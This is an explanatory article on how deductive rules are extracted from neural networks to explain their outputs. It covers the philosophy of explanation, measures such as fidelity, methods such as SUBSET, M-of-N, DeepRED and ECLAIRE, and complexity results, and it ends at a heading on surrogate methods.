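# Deductive rules as explanations of neural networks: how they are produced and why they are hard to understand

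## What is a deductive explanation of a neural network's output?

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs, such as the facts on a loan application or the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as an approval or the name of an object. Its designers choose the program's general form, and a training procedure then adjusts a large set of numbers inside it until the outputs on example cases are mostly right. The designers do not write the steps that lead from input to output. A deductive explanation of an output states a general rule and the fact that this case meets the rule's conditions, from which the output follows logically. For example, the rule might be that the network approves every applicant who has a steady job, no missed payments and no large debt. This applicant meets all three conditions, so the network approved the loan.

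Programs written as explicit rules, such as those in the logic programming language Prolog, are easy to explain deductively because anyone can print the rules that a run used, but a neural network contains no such rules. *Logic Based Explanations for Neural Networks* (Leite, de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) lists what people would gain if networks could justify their results: more trust in the model, more willingness to act on its outputs, and a better sense of when it is right or wrong. Greater trust and willingness to act are gains only if people can also tell a wrong output from a right one, so it matters a lot whether the justification is true of the network and whether its readers can follow it.

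### How a network arrives at an output

A very small network will do to show the parts. It has four inputs, each of them 1 for yes or 0 for no: a steady job (J), no missed payments (M), savings (S) and a large debt (D). It multiplies each input by a number, called the weight of that input, and adds up the results. It approves the loan when

3J + 3M + 2S − 3D ≥ 5

and refuses it otherwise. A positive weight pushes the total up and a negative weight pulls it down. Four yes/no inputs allow only sixteen kinds of applicant, so one small table can hold everything this network will ever do.

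| Applicant has | Total without large debt | Total with large debt |
|---|---|---|
| none of J, M, S | 0, refuse | −3, refuse |
| S only | 2, refuse | −1, refuse |
| J only | 3, refuse | 0, refuse |
| M only | 3, refuse | 0, refuse |
| J and S | 5, approve | 2, refuse |
| M and S | 5, approve | 2, refuse |
| J and M | 6, approve | 3, refuse |
| J, M and S | 8, approve | 5, approve |

Multiplying, adding and comparing with a threshold is the work of a single *unit*. Larger networks have many units, usually in layers. Each unit in the first layer takes its own weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant, and passes the total through some fixed function, often one that replaces any negative total with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's *activation*. For inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ, constant b and function f, the activation is

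a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer gives the output. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activations vary from case to case.

Even a small network has many such numbers. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, consists of images 28 pixels wide and 28 high, which makes 784 inputs. A network with one layer of 100 units between the pixels and its ten outputs, one for each digit, has 79,400 weights. The full list of weights is enough to compute the output for any image, but it is the same for every image, so it cannot by itself explain the output for a particular one. The activations are specific to the image, but they come without labels. Training favours correct outputs and does not require a unit to represent "a horizontal stroke" or anything else that has a name. Detecting a stroke may involve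 dozens of units, each of which also responds to other things. A weight cannot be interpreted alone either, because whether a positive weight on a pixel counts for or against a 7 depends on the weights in later layers. Reordering the 100 units along with their weights even produces a list that looks completely different but gives the same output for every image.

The loan network avoids most of these problems because each of its inputs has a name and only one unit stands between them and the output. Its weights can still mislead, though. The table shows that for any applicant with a steady job and no savings, swapping the job for savings leaves the output unchanged. But savings have a weight of 2 and a job has a weight of 3, so a reader who looked only at the weights would naturally conclude that the job counts for more.

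### Rule, cause and effect

The terms usually used to classify explanations by the kind of reasoning they require go back to the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In *Deduction, Induction, and Hypothesis* (1878), Peirce described three kinds of reasoning, each combining a rule, a case and a result. His example was a bag of beans. The rule is that all the beans from this bag are white, the case is that these beans are from this bag, and the result is that these beans are white. Deduction goes from the rule and the case to the result. Induction goes from the case and the result to the rule: these beans came from the bag and are white, so perhaps all of its beans are. Hypothesis, which Peirce later called abduction, goes from the rule and the result to the case: all the beans from this bag are white and these beans are white, so perhaps they came from the bag. The manuscript of a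 Lowell Lecture, *MS 475-476 (1903)*, describes abduction as framing a hypothesis to explain observed facts. Only deduction guarantees its conclusion; in the abduction example, the white beans could have come from somewhere else.

Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users' Decisions*, apply the scheme to explanations of AI outputs. They call Peirce's case the "cause" and his result the "effect", which here is the network's output. A rule or a cause is explicit when the interface displays it, and implicit when users must supply it from their own mental model. The word "cause" is slightly misleading, because it means only the fact about the particular case that meets the rule's conditions. Whether that fact caused the network's output is often unknown.

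Suppose a network has labelled a handwritten digit as a 7, the example Cau and colleagues use for images. An *inductive* explanation shows similar images that are also 7s. The person looking at them has causes and an effect and must guess the rule that connects them. The rule could depend on the bar across the top, the slant of the long stroke, or the lack of a closed loop, since the examples fit all of these.

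An *abductive* explanation shows the figure with some of its pixels highlighted according to how much they contributed to the network's answer. Cau and colleagues treat the highlighting as a hint of the rule because it gives the user an intuition of the weights at work. They leave the user to identify the cause by judging which highlighted parts mattered most.

A *deductive* explanation states both, so the reader doesn't have to infer either. It might name two features of the figure, a horizontal stroke at the top and a single stroke slanting down from its right end, and add the rule that a figure made of just these two strokes is a 7. According to Cau and colleagues, the user "only decides" whether to trust the explanation. That is still a substantial decision, because an explicit rule can misdescribe the network.

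The scheme fits highlighted pixels less well than it fits the other two styles. A patch of colour on one image is not a general statement, and it could equally be called a cause without a rule or a rule without a cause. Either way, the explanation is incomplete, and the person fills in the rest, perhaps without noticing. Confusingly, formal work on networks uses "abductive explanation" to mean something quite different, a smallest set of facts about a case that guarantees the output. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* remarks that even in this work, authors often misuse the notion of abduction.

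Most people in experiments are nonetheless shown highlighting. Cau, Spano and Tintarev (2020), in *Considerations for applying logical reasoning to explain neural network outputs*, looked at published explanations of networks and found that researchers who compare explanation techniques on users most often default unintentionally to abductive reasoning. They discuss whether its popularity reflects a balance between how technically difficult an explanation is to produce and how effective it is. They also converted an abductive explanation into the other two styles to identify what such conversions need.

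Peirce's three parts indicate what is needed to turn an abductive explanation into a deductive one. A person or another program has to name the highlighted pixels, so that a patch of forty of them becomes "a horizontal stroke at the top", and then supply a general rule that links the named features to the answer and holds for other figures too. Highlighting methods provide neither the names nor the rule. They score each pixel of one image, and those scores do not show what the network would do with another image. The names may misdescribe the pixels, or the rule may be false of the network, and either error can occur without the other. Converting to the inductive style is much easier because it only requires a search for similar images.

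A rule also takes more work to understand than a highlighted image, which a person can take in at a glance. The reader has to know what the rule's terms mean, check its conditions one by one and combine the answers. Without a rule, the reader still has to do this work. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), explanations made of separate "logic units" added nothing to a tutorial meant to help people rely on an AI system to the right degree. The paper suggests that participants found the units hard to follow because they had to connect and interpret them themselves, and that readable logical claims might have served them better. This is a conjecture, because the researchers did not ask participants how well they had understood.

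Evidence on deductive explanations of neural networks is limited. Cau and colleagues illustrate the three styles with six published systems. Their deductive example for images, by Whitten and colleagues, explains multi-layer perceptrons, which are plain layered networks like the digit network above, but it came without a user test. Their deductive example for text, by Riveiro and Thill, was tested on users, but it explains a naive Bayes classifier, which is a simpler statistical model and not a network. In Cau and colleagues' own experiments, the effects of the deductive style varied with the task and with the network's uncertainty.

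### Explanation as derivation from a law

Philosophers of science had argued for decades about whether a derivation explains anything before anyone asked the question of neural networks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* dates the modern debate from the "deductive-nomological" model (from *nomos*, Greek for law), whose most influential statement came from Carl Hempel, partly in work with Paul Oppenheim. Science, wrote Hempel and Oppenheim, in *The Logic of Explanation*, in 1948, aims to answer the question "why?" and not only the question "what?". Their answer to a why-question has a fixed form:

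- general laws L₁, L₂, …
- particular conditions C₁, C₂, …
- therefore the event E.

The event must follow logically from the laws and conditions together. The premises must include at least one law that the derivation needs. They must also be true and have content that observation could test, though Hempel and Oppenheim granted that this last requirement was redundant, given the others. For example, a shadow is 20 feet long because the flagpole is 15 feet tall, the sun is about 37 degrees above the horizon, and light travels in straight lines. A deductive explanation of a network has the same form, with the rule as the law, the cause as the particular condition, and the output as the event.

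A deductive rule is easier to test than an explanation that highlights pixels or shows similar examples. The rule predicts the network's outputs on new cases, so a single counterexample refutes it, such as an applicant who meets the conditions for approval but is refused. It is hard to think of an image that would refute a set of highlighted pixels.

Hempel's requirement that an explanation contain a law, and not just a regularity, also matters in practice. Suppose everyone with savings in a bank's records also has a steady job and no large debt. The loan network approves all of these people, so "the network approves everyone with savings" is true of every case on file. Then someone applies who has savings but no job, and whose record shows missed payments. The total is 2, and the network refuses. The rule described the bank's customers rather than the network, and checking it against the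 same customers again could not have revealed this. To describe the network, an extracted rule must, like a law, also hold for cases that have not come up.

Truth, generality and valid logic are still not sufficient for an explanation, as two standard counterexamples show. One reverses the flagpole example. From the length of the shadow, the position of the sun and the same law of optics, one can derive that the pole is 15 feet tall. This derivation meets the same conditions as the original, but no one thinks the pole is 15 feet tall because of its shadow. The same reversal works for the loan network. If it approved an applicant without savings, the applicant must have a steady job, because the only approval without savings in the table is for people with a job, no missed payments and no large debt. But the approval does not explain the job. A less obvious case is the rule that the network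 has approved everyone to whom the bank sends a loan contract. The rule may hold without exception, and the output follows from it, but the contract comes after the approval and so played no part in it.

In the other counterexample, which Henry Kyburg and Wesley Salmon raised against the model, someone hexes a teaspoon of salt and puts it in water. All hexed salt dissolves in water, and this salt was hexed and is in water, so it dissolves. The premises are true and the argument is valid, but the hex is irrelevant because salt that has not been hexed dissolves just as well. An explanation of a network can go wrong in the same way. The rule "The network approves everyone who applies on a Tuesday and has a steady job, no missed payments and no large debt" is true, and it implies that the network approves a Tuesday applicant who meets the other conditions. But the day is irrelevant because it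 is not one of the network's inputs.

An unnecessary fact in a rule is harder to spot when it adds to the network's total than when it is plainly irrelevant, like the day of the week. Suppose an applicant has a job, no missed payments, savings and no large debt, for a total of 8. A rule that lists all four facts is true, but it would still hold without the savings. They added 2 to the total, and the other three facts bring it to 6, which is enough for approval. Any one of the four facts could be dropped if the other three stayed, so no particular fact is the superfluous one. A person who reads the full rule will probably assume that the network requires all four facts and misjudge an applicant who has only three.

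Hempel's conditions also allow the digit network itself to count as a complete explanation of its output. Its 79,400 weights and its arithmetic make up a general statement that is true of the network, and the output follows from that statement and the pixels of an image. Yet the weights and arithmetic are what people wanted explained in the first place. Hempel's conditions allow this because they concern the logical relation between statements and not what the statements do for a reader. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* describes a different tradition, associated with cognitive science, which holds that explaining is a purely cognitive activity and that an explanation is a kind of mental representation. On that view, a derivation that no one can take in has not yet explained anything. Researchers who study rules for networks tend to need both ideas, since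 they want rules that entail the network's outputs and that a person can grasp, and a rule that meets one of these requirements well may meet the other badly.

### Measuring a rule

A loan officer might find it convenient to approve anyone with a steady job and no missed payments, and refuse everyone else. The *fidelity* of this rule is the share of cases on which it gives the same output as the network. They agree on thirteen of the sixteen kinds of applicant, so the fidelity is 81 per cent. The rule approves people with a job, no missed payments, no savings and a large debt, whom the network refuses, and it refuses two kinds of debt-free applicant with savings, whom the network approves. This calculation treats all sixteen kinds as equally common. Among real applicants they would not be, so the same rule could have a much higher fidelity at one bank than at another.

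*Accuracy* is the share of cases in which an output matches the true answer, such as whether a loan applicant would in fact repay. The network and the rule each have their own accuracy, which is distinct from the rule's fidelity. A rule that copies the network's mistakes has high fidelity but is no more accurate than the network. The officer's rule may be right about an applicant when the network is wrong, which would make it a better lending policy but not a better explanation of what the network did.

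*Coverage* is the share of cases to which a rule applies. The rule "If the applicant has a steady job and no missed payments, the network approves" applies to four of the sixteen kinds of applicant, or 25 per cent, and gives no prediction for the rest. It matches the network's output for three of those four. Adding the condition "and no large debt" makes the rule correct whenever it applies, but reduces its coverage to two of the sixteen. Describing the network completely takes several such rules, and the reader has to keep track of them all.

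*Comprehensibility* is how well people can follow a rule, apply it and reason with it. To test this, a researcher might describe a new applicant and ask people what the network will do, or describe an applicant it refused and ask which single change would have led to approval. A computer can calculate the other three measures from a file of cases, but measuring comprehensibility requires human participants, and the result may depend on who they are and what they already know about loans.

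## How is a rule read from a network's weights and activations?

For a network with four yes/no inputs, a table of every possible case is enough to find true rules and test them. Most networks have too many possible inputs for a table, but a program can work from the weights instead, since they determine the network's output for every input. The oldest rule-extraction methods examine each unit separately. They search for sets of inputs that are enough to switch the unit on, write a rule for each set, and then combine the rules of all the units until they refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. Researchers call this approach *decompositional* because it takes the network apart. Other methods ignore the weights and learn rules from the outputs alone.

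### Searching one unit

The search treats a unit as either on or off. A set of facts is enough to turn the unit on if the weighted total reaches the threshold whatever the remaining inputs are. To test a set, the program gives each remaining input the value that makes the total lowest, which is 0 if the input's weight is positive and 1 if it is negative.

The loan network approves when 3J + 3M + 2S − 3D ≥ 5. The lowest possible total is −3, for an applicant with a large debt, missed payments, no steady job and no savings. Knowing that the applicant has a steady job raises this guaranteed minimum by 3. Knowing that there are no missed payments raises it by 3, savings by 2, and no large debt by 3, because the penalty is removed. A set of facts therefore guarantees approval if its contributions add up to at least 8, the difference between −3 and 5.

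The program starts with single facts, which contribute 3 at most, and goes on to pairs, which contribute 6 at most. None of these is enough. Every set of three facts is enough, since even the weakest contributes 3 + 3 + 2 = 8. The set of all four works too, but the program discards it because the shorter rules already cover that applicant. Four rules remain. The network approves anyone who has

- a steady job, no missed payments and savings;
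- a steady job, no missed payments and no large debt;
- a steady job, savings and no large debt; or
- no missed payments, savings and no large debt.

Together these rules match the network on all sixteen kinds of applicant. Each of the four facts appears in exactly three of the rules, so a steady job counts for no more than savings in the rules, even though it has a larger weight in the network.

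The signs of the weights reduce the number of sets the program has to consider. Savings never count against an applicant, so the program doesn't need to consider rules that require someone to have no savings. Each fact is then either in a set or out of it, which makes 2⁴ = 16 sets instead of 3⁴ = 81. But the number still doubles with every extra input. Even if every pixel were pure black or white, a unit connected to all 784 pixels of an MNIST image would have 2⁷⁸⁴ sets, a number with 237 digits.

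Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, call this kind of search SUBSET and use it as the baseline for their own method. Practical versions have to limit the search. An earlier program by Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule but still produced more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs.

SUBSET also assumes that after training, almost every unit's activation is close to either 0 or 1, so a connection to the next unit carries either its full weight or nothing. The units in Towell and Shavlik's networks pass their totals through an S-shaped function with results between 0 and 1. Units that replace negative totals with zero, which are common in newer networks, fit the assumption badly because they can be barely on or strongly on, and the difference may decide what the next layer does.

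### Joining the units

The loan network has a single unit, so its rules already relate inputs to outputs. Suppose another bank's network has two *hidden* units, which sit between the inputs and the output. Unit A is on when J + M + S ≥ 2, unit B is on when D − S ≥ 1, and the network approves when A − B ≥ 1. The search finds three rules for A, since any two of a job, no missed payments and savings switch it on. It finds one rule for B, which is on for applicants with a large debt and no savings. The output's only rule is that the network approves if A is on and B is off.

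A loan officer cannot use that rule, because A and B are not facts about an applicant. The program therefore replaces each of them with the conditions that produce it. There are three ways for A to be on and two ways for B to be off (no large debt, or some savings), which gives 3 × 2 = 6 rules. The program then deletes three of them as redundant. For example, "a job, savings and no large debt" adds nothing to "a job and savings". Under the three remaining rules, the network approves anyone with a job and savings, anyone with savings and no missed payments, and anyone with a job, no missed payments and no large debt.

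In a deeper network, the program repeats the substitution one layer at a time. The final rules don't mention the hidden units, so they would equally well describe a network that computed the same outputs in a different way. Keeping the hidden units in the rules would show how the network computes its outputs, but this helps a reader only if each unit stands for something that has a name.

Substitution also increases the number of rules. If an output rule has ten conditions on hidden units, and three different rules can satisfy each condition, the expansion contains 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules before any are deleted.

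### Counting conditions instead of listing them

The four rules of the loan network can be written as one simple M-of-N rule: the network approves anyone who meets at least 3 of the 4 conditions "steady job", "no missed payments", "savings" and "no large debt". Units naturally produce such rules because adding up weights of similar size and comparing the total with a threshold amounts to counting.

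With four conditions the short form is a convenience, but its advantage grows quickly. A unit that is on when at least 5 of 10 conditions hold has one ordinary rule for every way of choosing five conditions from ten, and there are

10! / (5! × 5!) = 252

ways. Each rule has five conditions, so the list contains 1,260 conditions in all. For "at least 10 of 20" it would contain 184,756 rules.

No other set of ordinary rules can be shorter than the list of 252. If exactly five of the ten conditions hold, a correct rule that covers that case must require all five, because a rule that left one out would also apply when only the other four held. Each case with exactly five conditions therefore needs its own rule, and there are 252 such cases. The list and the statement "at least five of the ten conditions hold" are both true, complete and fully explicit, but a person can remember only the statement.

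Towell and Shavlik noticed that the long lists from SUBSET often concealed M-of-N rules, and designed a method to look for these directly. It has six steps:

1. Group the connections into each unit by similar weight.
2. Replace every weight in a group with the group's average.
3. Remove groups that never decide whether the unit is on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the thresholds, to repair damage from the earlier steps.
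5. Write each unit as a rule that compares a weighted count of conditions with a threshold.
6. Where possible, replace the weights and threshold with a plain "M of these N".

Their example is a unit with seven inputs, four with weights of about 1.1 and three with weights of about 6.1. One strong input and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, while two strong inputs add up to 12.2. The unit's threshold lies between these totals, so the weak inputs never change whether the unit activates. The method drops them, and the unit's rule becomes "at least 2 of these 3 strong inputs".

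Whoever extracts the rules chooses how similar weights must be to be merged. Towell and Shavlik stopped merging groups once they were 0.25 apart. At that setting, the loan network's weight for savings (2) would stay separate from those for a job and for no missed payments (3), giving three rules instead of one. Getting the single rule "at least 3 of 4" requires a looser setting and replacing the input "large debt" with "no large debt". The weights are then 3, 3, 2 and 3, with a threshold of 8. Averaging makes each weight 2.75, so any three conditions add up to 8.25 and any two to only 5.5, and the network's outputs stay the same.

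In a larger network, averaging may well change some outputs. The final rules describe the altered network exactly but the original only approximately. The third step can also introduce errors, because part of it relies on the training examples. The program removes a group of connections if no example needed it, but a new case could still depend on one of those connections.

Towell and Shavlik tested both methods on two problems from molecular biology: recognising promoters, the short DNA sequences that initiate gene expression, and finding splice junctions, the boundaries of stretches that cells remove when making proteins. On the promoter network, SUBSET produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions and a fidelity of 87 per cent, while the M-of-N rules had a fidelity of 99 per cent. On the splice-junction network, SUBSET's 364 rules reached 86 per cent and the M-of-N rules 93 per cent. All the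 fidelity figures are for the networks' training examples.

The M-of-N rules had high overall fidelity but often failed to reproduce the networks' mistakes. When the promoter network was wrong about an example, the rules gave the same wrong answer only 10 per cent of the time, and 31 per cent of the time for splice junctions. On new splice-junction examples, the rules were slightly more accurate than the network. Towell and Shavlik attribute this to the removal of weak connections that had fitted chance patterns in the training data. But the rules, like the loan officer's rule, explain the networks' mistakes poorly.

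The promoter network had about 3,000 connections, and the method reduced it to nine rules. Five of the nine are still weighted sums. One of them multiplies the number of matches with a DNA pattern by 3.8, adds 3.0 for each match with another pattern, subtracts 3.0 for each match with a third, and requires a total above 10. Towell and Shavlik admit that the rules are "somewhat murky" but consider them far easier to understand than the network. They based this judgment on counting rules and conditions and on their own reading of the rules, and did not test other readers.

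Even so, the extracted rules suggested that the twist of the DNA molecule matters less in marking a promoter than biologists had proposed. The initial network included units for the twist, but none of the extracted rules used them. Towell and Shavlik could see this only because the units had names. They had built the network from textbook rules, with a unit for each term, and assumed that training did not change much what each unit stood for. An ordinary network starts from random weights, so its hidden units have no such names, and a rule for one of them can only refer to it by a label such as "unit 37".

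### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Most early methods could handle only networks with one hidden layer. In *DeepRED* (2016), Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen extended the approach to deep networks, which have several. They knew of no earlier extraction method tested on such a network.

DeepRED replaces the search through weights with *decision trees*. A decision tree puts a case through a series of two-way tests until it reaches an answer, and the path to each answer is a rule. DeepRED records all the network's activations on the training examples and learns a tree that predicts the output from the activations in the last hidden layer. A path in this tree might be "if unit 2 is above 0.5 and unit 1 is at most 0.6, the output is class 1". For each condition in these rules, DeepRED learns another tree that predicts whether the condition holds from the activations one layer further back. It repeats this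 until it reaches the inputs, then merges the rules from all the layers by substitution, deleting contradictory rules and redundant conditions.

Fitting the trees determines the cut-off points, so units no longer have to be simply on or off. However, the rules now come from recorded activations instead of the weights. A DeepRED rule therefore holds for the examples that produced it and perhaps for others, while a SUBSET rule for a unit holds for every input if the on/off assumption is right.

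Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks, with various settings. About 46 per cent of the runs failed because they needed more than 10,000 megabytes of memory or more than 24 hours. The hardest network distinguished the digit 1 from other digits in MNIST images, and its hidden layers had only 10 and 5 units. Only 4 of the 21 runs on this network finished, and none would have finished without a preliminary step that removed unimportant pixels.

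On an artificial task that involved comparing one input with another, which is awkward for a tree, DeepRED's best rules were more faithful and much shorter than those from a single tree learned from the network's outputs. On a similar task without such comparisons, the single tree did much better.

The most instructive of the five networks computes parity, which is whether the number of 1s among eight yes/no inputs is odd or even. A tree learned from the network's outputs never did better than chance. DeepRED reproduced the network perfectly from only 59 per cent of the possible inputs, because the network worked in stages that were each easy to learn. But the perfect rule set has 128 rules of eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions. No smaller set of ordinary rules is correct, because changing any one input changes the output, so every rule must mention all eight. "Count the 1s and see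 whether the number is odd" describes the same function, but it cannot be written in DeepRED's rule language. An M-of-N rule would not help either, because parity does not depend on a single threshold.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute DeepRED's failures to the way it substitutes one condition at a time. If a rule about hidden units has two conditions, DeepRED finds a set of input rules for each and must then combine every member of one set with every member of the other. Their method, ECLAIRE, checks which training examples meet both conditions, then learns a decision tree that predicts directly from the inputs whether an example does. If five paths in the tree lead to "yes", the original rule becomes five rules, and there are no sets to combine.

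ECLAIRE does this for every hidden layer independently and pools the results. For a new case, all the rules whose conditions hold vote on the output. Other rules may outvote a rule that applies to the case, so explaining the output requires the whole set of applicable rules.

The table below compares ECLAIRE with an improved variant of DeepRED and with a tree learned from the network's outputs. It gives each method's fidelity, average number of rules and running time on a laptop for six tasks.

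| Task | DeepRED variant | ECLAIRE | Tree from outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR of two inputs among ten | 88.1%, 9,150 rules, 391 s | 91.4%, 87 rules, 4 s | 53.0%, 1 rule, 0.2 s |
| Breast cancer, immune-stain subtype | 92.3%, 4,141 rules, 329 s | 94.7%, 48 rules, 61 s | 93.0%, 22 rules, 21 s |
| Breast cancer, tissue subtype | 89.3%, 599 rules, 523 s | 89.4%, 30 rules, 54 s | 89.3%, 13 rules, 17 s |
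| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0%, 5,143 rules, 708 s | 87.4%, 396 rules, 58 s | 85.4%, 58 rules, 3 s |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4%, 263 rules, 3,983 s | 94.6%, 1,485 rules, 2,931 s | 94.1%, 151 rules, 87 s |
| Recognising 26 letters | 4.1%, 16,203 rules, 2,849 s | 55.7%, 1,219 rules, 473 s | 60.3%, 468 rules, 5 s |

ECLAIRE's fidelity is at least as high as the DeepRED variant's on all six tasks, and it needs far fewer rules on five of them. It is also more stable. On the XOR task, the DeepRED variant's rule count varied so much between runs that the standard deviation was larger than the average.

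On five of the six tasks, the tree built without using the network's internals (last column) came within two percentage points of ECLAIRE or beat it, always with fewer rules and in less time. The exception is the XOR task, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two particular inputs is above one half. Neither input alone helps predict the answer, so a tree that tests one input at a time has no good first test. ECLAIRE did better because the network had already learned to combine the two inputs, but it still produced 87 rules for a task that four rules with two conditions each would solve.

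Adding the original inputs as one more layer for ECLAIRE to learn from raised its fidelity on the letters to 64.7 per cent, but also raised the number of rules to 1,842. All three methods reached 89 per cent fidelity on the tissue subtypes, but this may be a small achievement because 91.3 per cent of the cases belong to one class. A rule that always predicted that class would probably match the network about as often.

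Both methods are now mainly of historical interest as attempts to make the unit-by-unit approach work on deep networks. The largest network in the ECLAIRE tests had only 248 units across five hidden layers, yet the extracted rules numbered well over a thousand. Some later work changes the network rather than the extraction method. In *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, a follow-up from the DeepRED group, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz retrain a deep network to make rules easier to extract. Language models are many orders of magnitude larger and need different techniques.

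### Turning a network into an exact tree

DeepRED and ECLAIRE approximate the network, but a large class of networks can be translated exactly into a decision tree. The translation works for networks whose units replace negative totals with zero and leave positive totals unchanged. These units are *piecewise linear*, because each outputs zero when off and a weighted sum of its inputs when on. Once we know which units are on, the whole network reduces to a single weighted sum of its inputs.

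Consider a loan network with two inputs, income and debt, both in thousands. One hidden unit computes income − 30, the other computes debt − 10, and each gives zero if its result is negative. The network approves if the activation of the income unit minus twice that of the debt unit is at least 5. There are four possibilities:

- Both units are off. The total is 0, and the network refuses.
- Only the debt unit is on. The total is negative, and the network refuses.
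- Only the income unit is on. The network approves if income − 30 ≥ 5, that is, if income is at least 35.
- Both units are on. The network approves if (income − 30) − 2 × (debt − 10) ≥ 5, that is, if income − 2 × debt ≥ 15.

A tree can give the network's output in every case by testing whether income is above 30, then whether debt is above 10, and then applying the matching formula. The same method works for a network of any size. For a deeper network, the tree tests the units of the first layer, determines which weighted sums the second layer will receive, tests that layer's units, and so on to the output.

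In *Towards Interpretable ANNs*, Nguyen, Kasmarik and Abbass (2020) wrote a program that does this conversion and measured 100 per cent fidelity on all twenty of their problems. The difficulty is size, because every hidden unit adds a test and can double the number of paths. Ten hidden units allow up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths, and the digit network's 100 units allow up to 2¹⁰⁰, about 10³⁰.

Some paths contain contradictory tests, and the program can delete those. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues on networks with two hidden layers of five units each, deletion and pruning left an average of 10 to 282 rules, depending on the problem. Deletion is less likely to help with the digit network because it has more inputs than hidden units. The hidden units in such a network can usually be on or off in any combination, unless the limits on pixel values exclude some combinations.

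The rules of an exact tree are also hard to read one at a time. One of the problems was to decide from a pixel's amounts of blue, green and red (B, G and R, each from 0 to 255) whether it shows human skin. A tree learned from the network's outputs contained this rule:

*If B > 92, G ≤ 157 and R > 231, the pixel is skin.*

A rule from the exact tree has eleven conditions, all of which involve all three colours. The first is

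−0.47B + 1.51G + 0.04R > −5.23.

The exact tree had fewer rules for this problem, an average of 29 against the simpler tree's 48, but each rule needed eleven conditions, compared with between two and three in the simpler tree. The simpler tree's fidelity was about 92 per cent, so it disagreed with the network on roughly one pixel in twelve. Anyone with a calculator can check whether a pixel meets the exact tree's eleven conditions, but it is hard to say what the pixels that meet them have in common. Nguyen and colleagues resorted to drawing the rules as regions on a colour map.

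### Which problems are hard

Results from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, make it unlikely that a program could, for networks in general, find a short exact rule set whenever one exists. *On the complexity of rule extraction from neural networks and network-querying* (Golea, 1996) is an early work on the subject. The results are easy to overstate because "rule extraction" covers several problems, some of which are simple.

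Checking a rule is easy for a single threshold unit like the original loan network. The program assumes the worst about the inputs that the rule leaves out, does one addition, and compares the total with the threshold. Finding one shortest rule is also easy. The program adds conditions in order of their contribution, largest first, until the total is high enough. Only listing all the rules can take very long, because there can be so many, as in the 252-rule example.

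Once a network has hidden units, finding the smallest set of rules that reproduces it exactly is *NP-hard*. A method that always solved this problem quickly could also quickly solve a huge class of other problems, including many with no known quick method. "Quickly" means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The problem is NP-hard because a network of threshold units can compute any formula of propositional logic, so we can build one that approves exactly when a given formula is true. If the formula can never be true, the smallest set of approval rules is empty. Otherwise it contains at least one rule. Finding the smallest set therefore also settles whether the formula can be true, and deciding that is the standard example of a problem with no known quick method.

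Even checking a supplied rule is hard. Wurm (2025) proves in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that deciding whether given rules hold for every possible input is co-NP-complete. A counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but no known method can always establish quickly that none exists. The result covers rules that set limits on single inputs, rules with weighted sums like those for skin, and M-of-N rules. It applies to networks of the piecewise linear units described above and to networks with only on/off units and weights of −1, 0 and 1.

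The proof for piecewise linear networks again starts from a logical formula. Wurm builds a network whose inputs stand for the formula's variables and whose output can reach 1 only if some choice of values makes the formula true. The rule to check is "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, the output is below 1". This rule holds exactly when the formula can never be true, so checking the rule determines whether any choice of values makes the formula true.

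These results concern the worst case. No quick method works for all networks unless one exists for all those other problems too, but a particular trained network may be much easier than the ones in the proofs. ECLAIRE's running time grows only as a power of the number of examples, which is consistent with these results because ECLAIRE doesn't guarantee that its rules are exact. According to Wurm, many extraction methods similarly rely on randomness or approximation, and in thirty years of such work no one had studied verifying the resulting rules.

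### Shallow and deep networks

*Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviews 89 papers that propose ways to extract rules. In a feedforward network, signals pass only from the inputs towards the outputs, as in all the examples above. The papers contain 81 distinct methods, the earliest from 1988. Of these, 78 describe a network's overall behaviour and 3 explain single outputs. Most of the methods were designed for networks with at most three hidden layers. Research flourished in the 1990s, declined, and picked up again when interest in explaining networks returned.

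Few of the methods suit deep networks, partly because of the computing time they need. El Mekkaoui and colleagues also raise a more basic doubt. Unit-by-unit extraction assumes that a single hidden unit stands for something meaningful, but networks tend to spread each concept, such as a stroke of a digit, over many units. The natural intermediate terms for a rule may therefore be patterns across groups of units. Even with unlimited computing time, a correct rule about one unit could correspond to nothing that a person could name.

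The field's usual measure of comprehensibility doesn't capture this problem either. The review defines comprehensibility by the number and length of the rules, and Zilke et al. and Espinosa Zarlenga et al. measure it in much the same way. By this standard, a rule with three conditions on unnamed units is as easy to understand as one with three conditions on income, savings and debt.

In their review, El Mekkaoui and colleagues favour methods for deep networks that treat the network as a black box and fit a simpler model to its outputs. These methods work with any network design, need no access to the weights, and don't have to interpret hidden units because their rules are written in terms of the inputs. El Mekkaoui and colleagues warn, however, that the rules are approximations and may describe the network incompletely or inaccurately. The ECLAIRE tests suggest that the same is true of rules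 extracted from inside the network.

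## How is a rule learned from a second model that copies the network?

A program can copy a network as a black box by feeding it inputs, recording its outputs, and fitting a simpler model, usually a decision tree or a set of rules, to the resulting pairs. This second model is the *surrogate*, and its rules serve as the explanation. Researchers call the approach *pedagogical* because the surrogate learns from the network's outputs. The trees in the last column of the ECLAIRE comparison came from the simplest version, which uses only the network's outputs on the training examples. Most surrogate methods also use the network to label artificial inputs.

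### TREPAN

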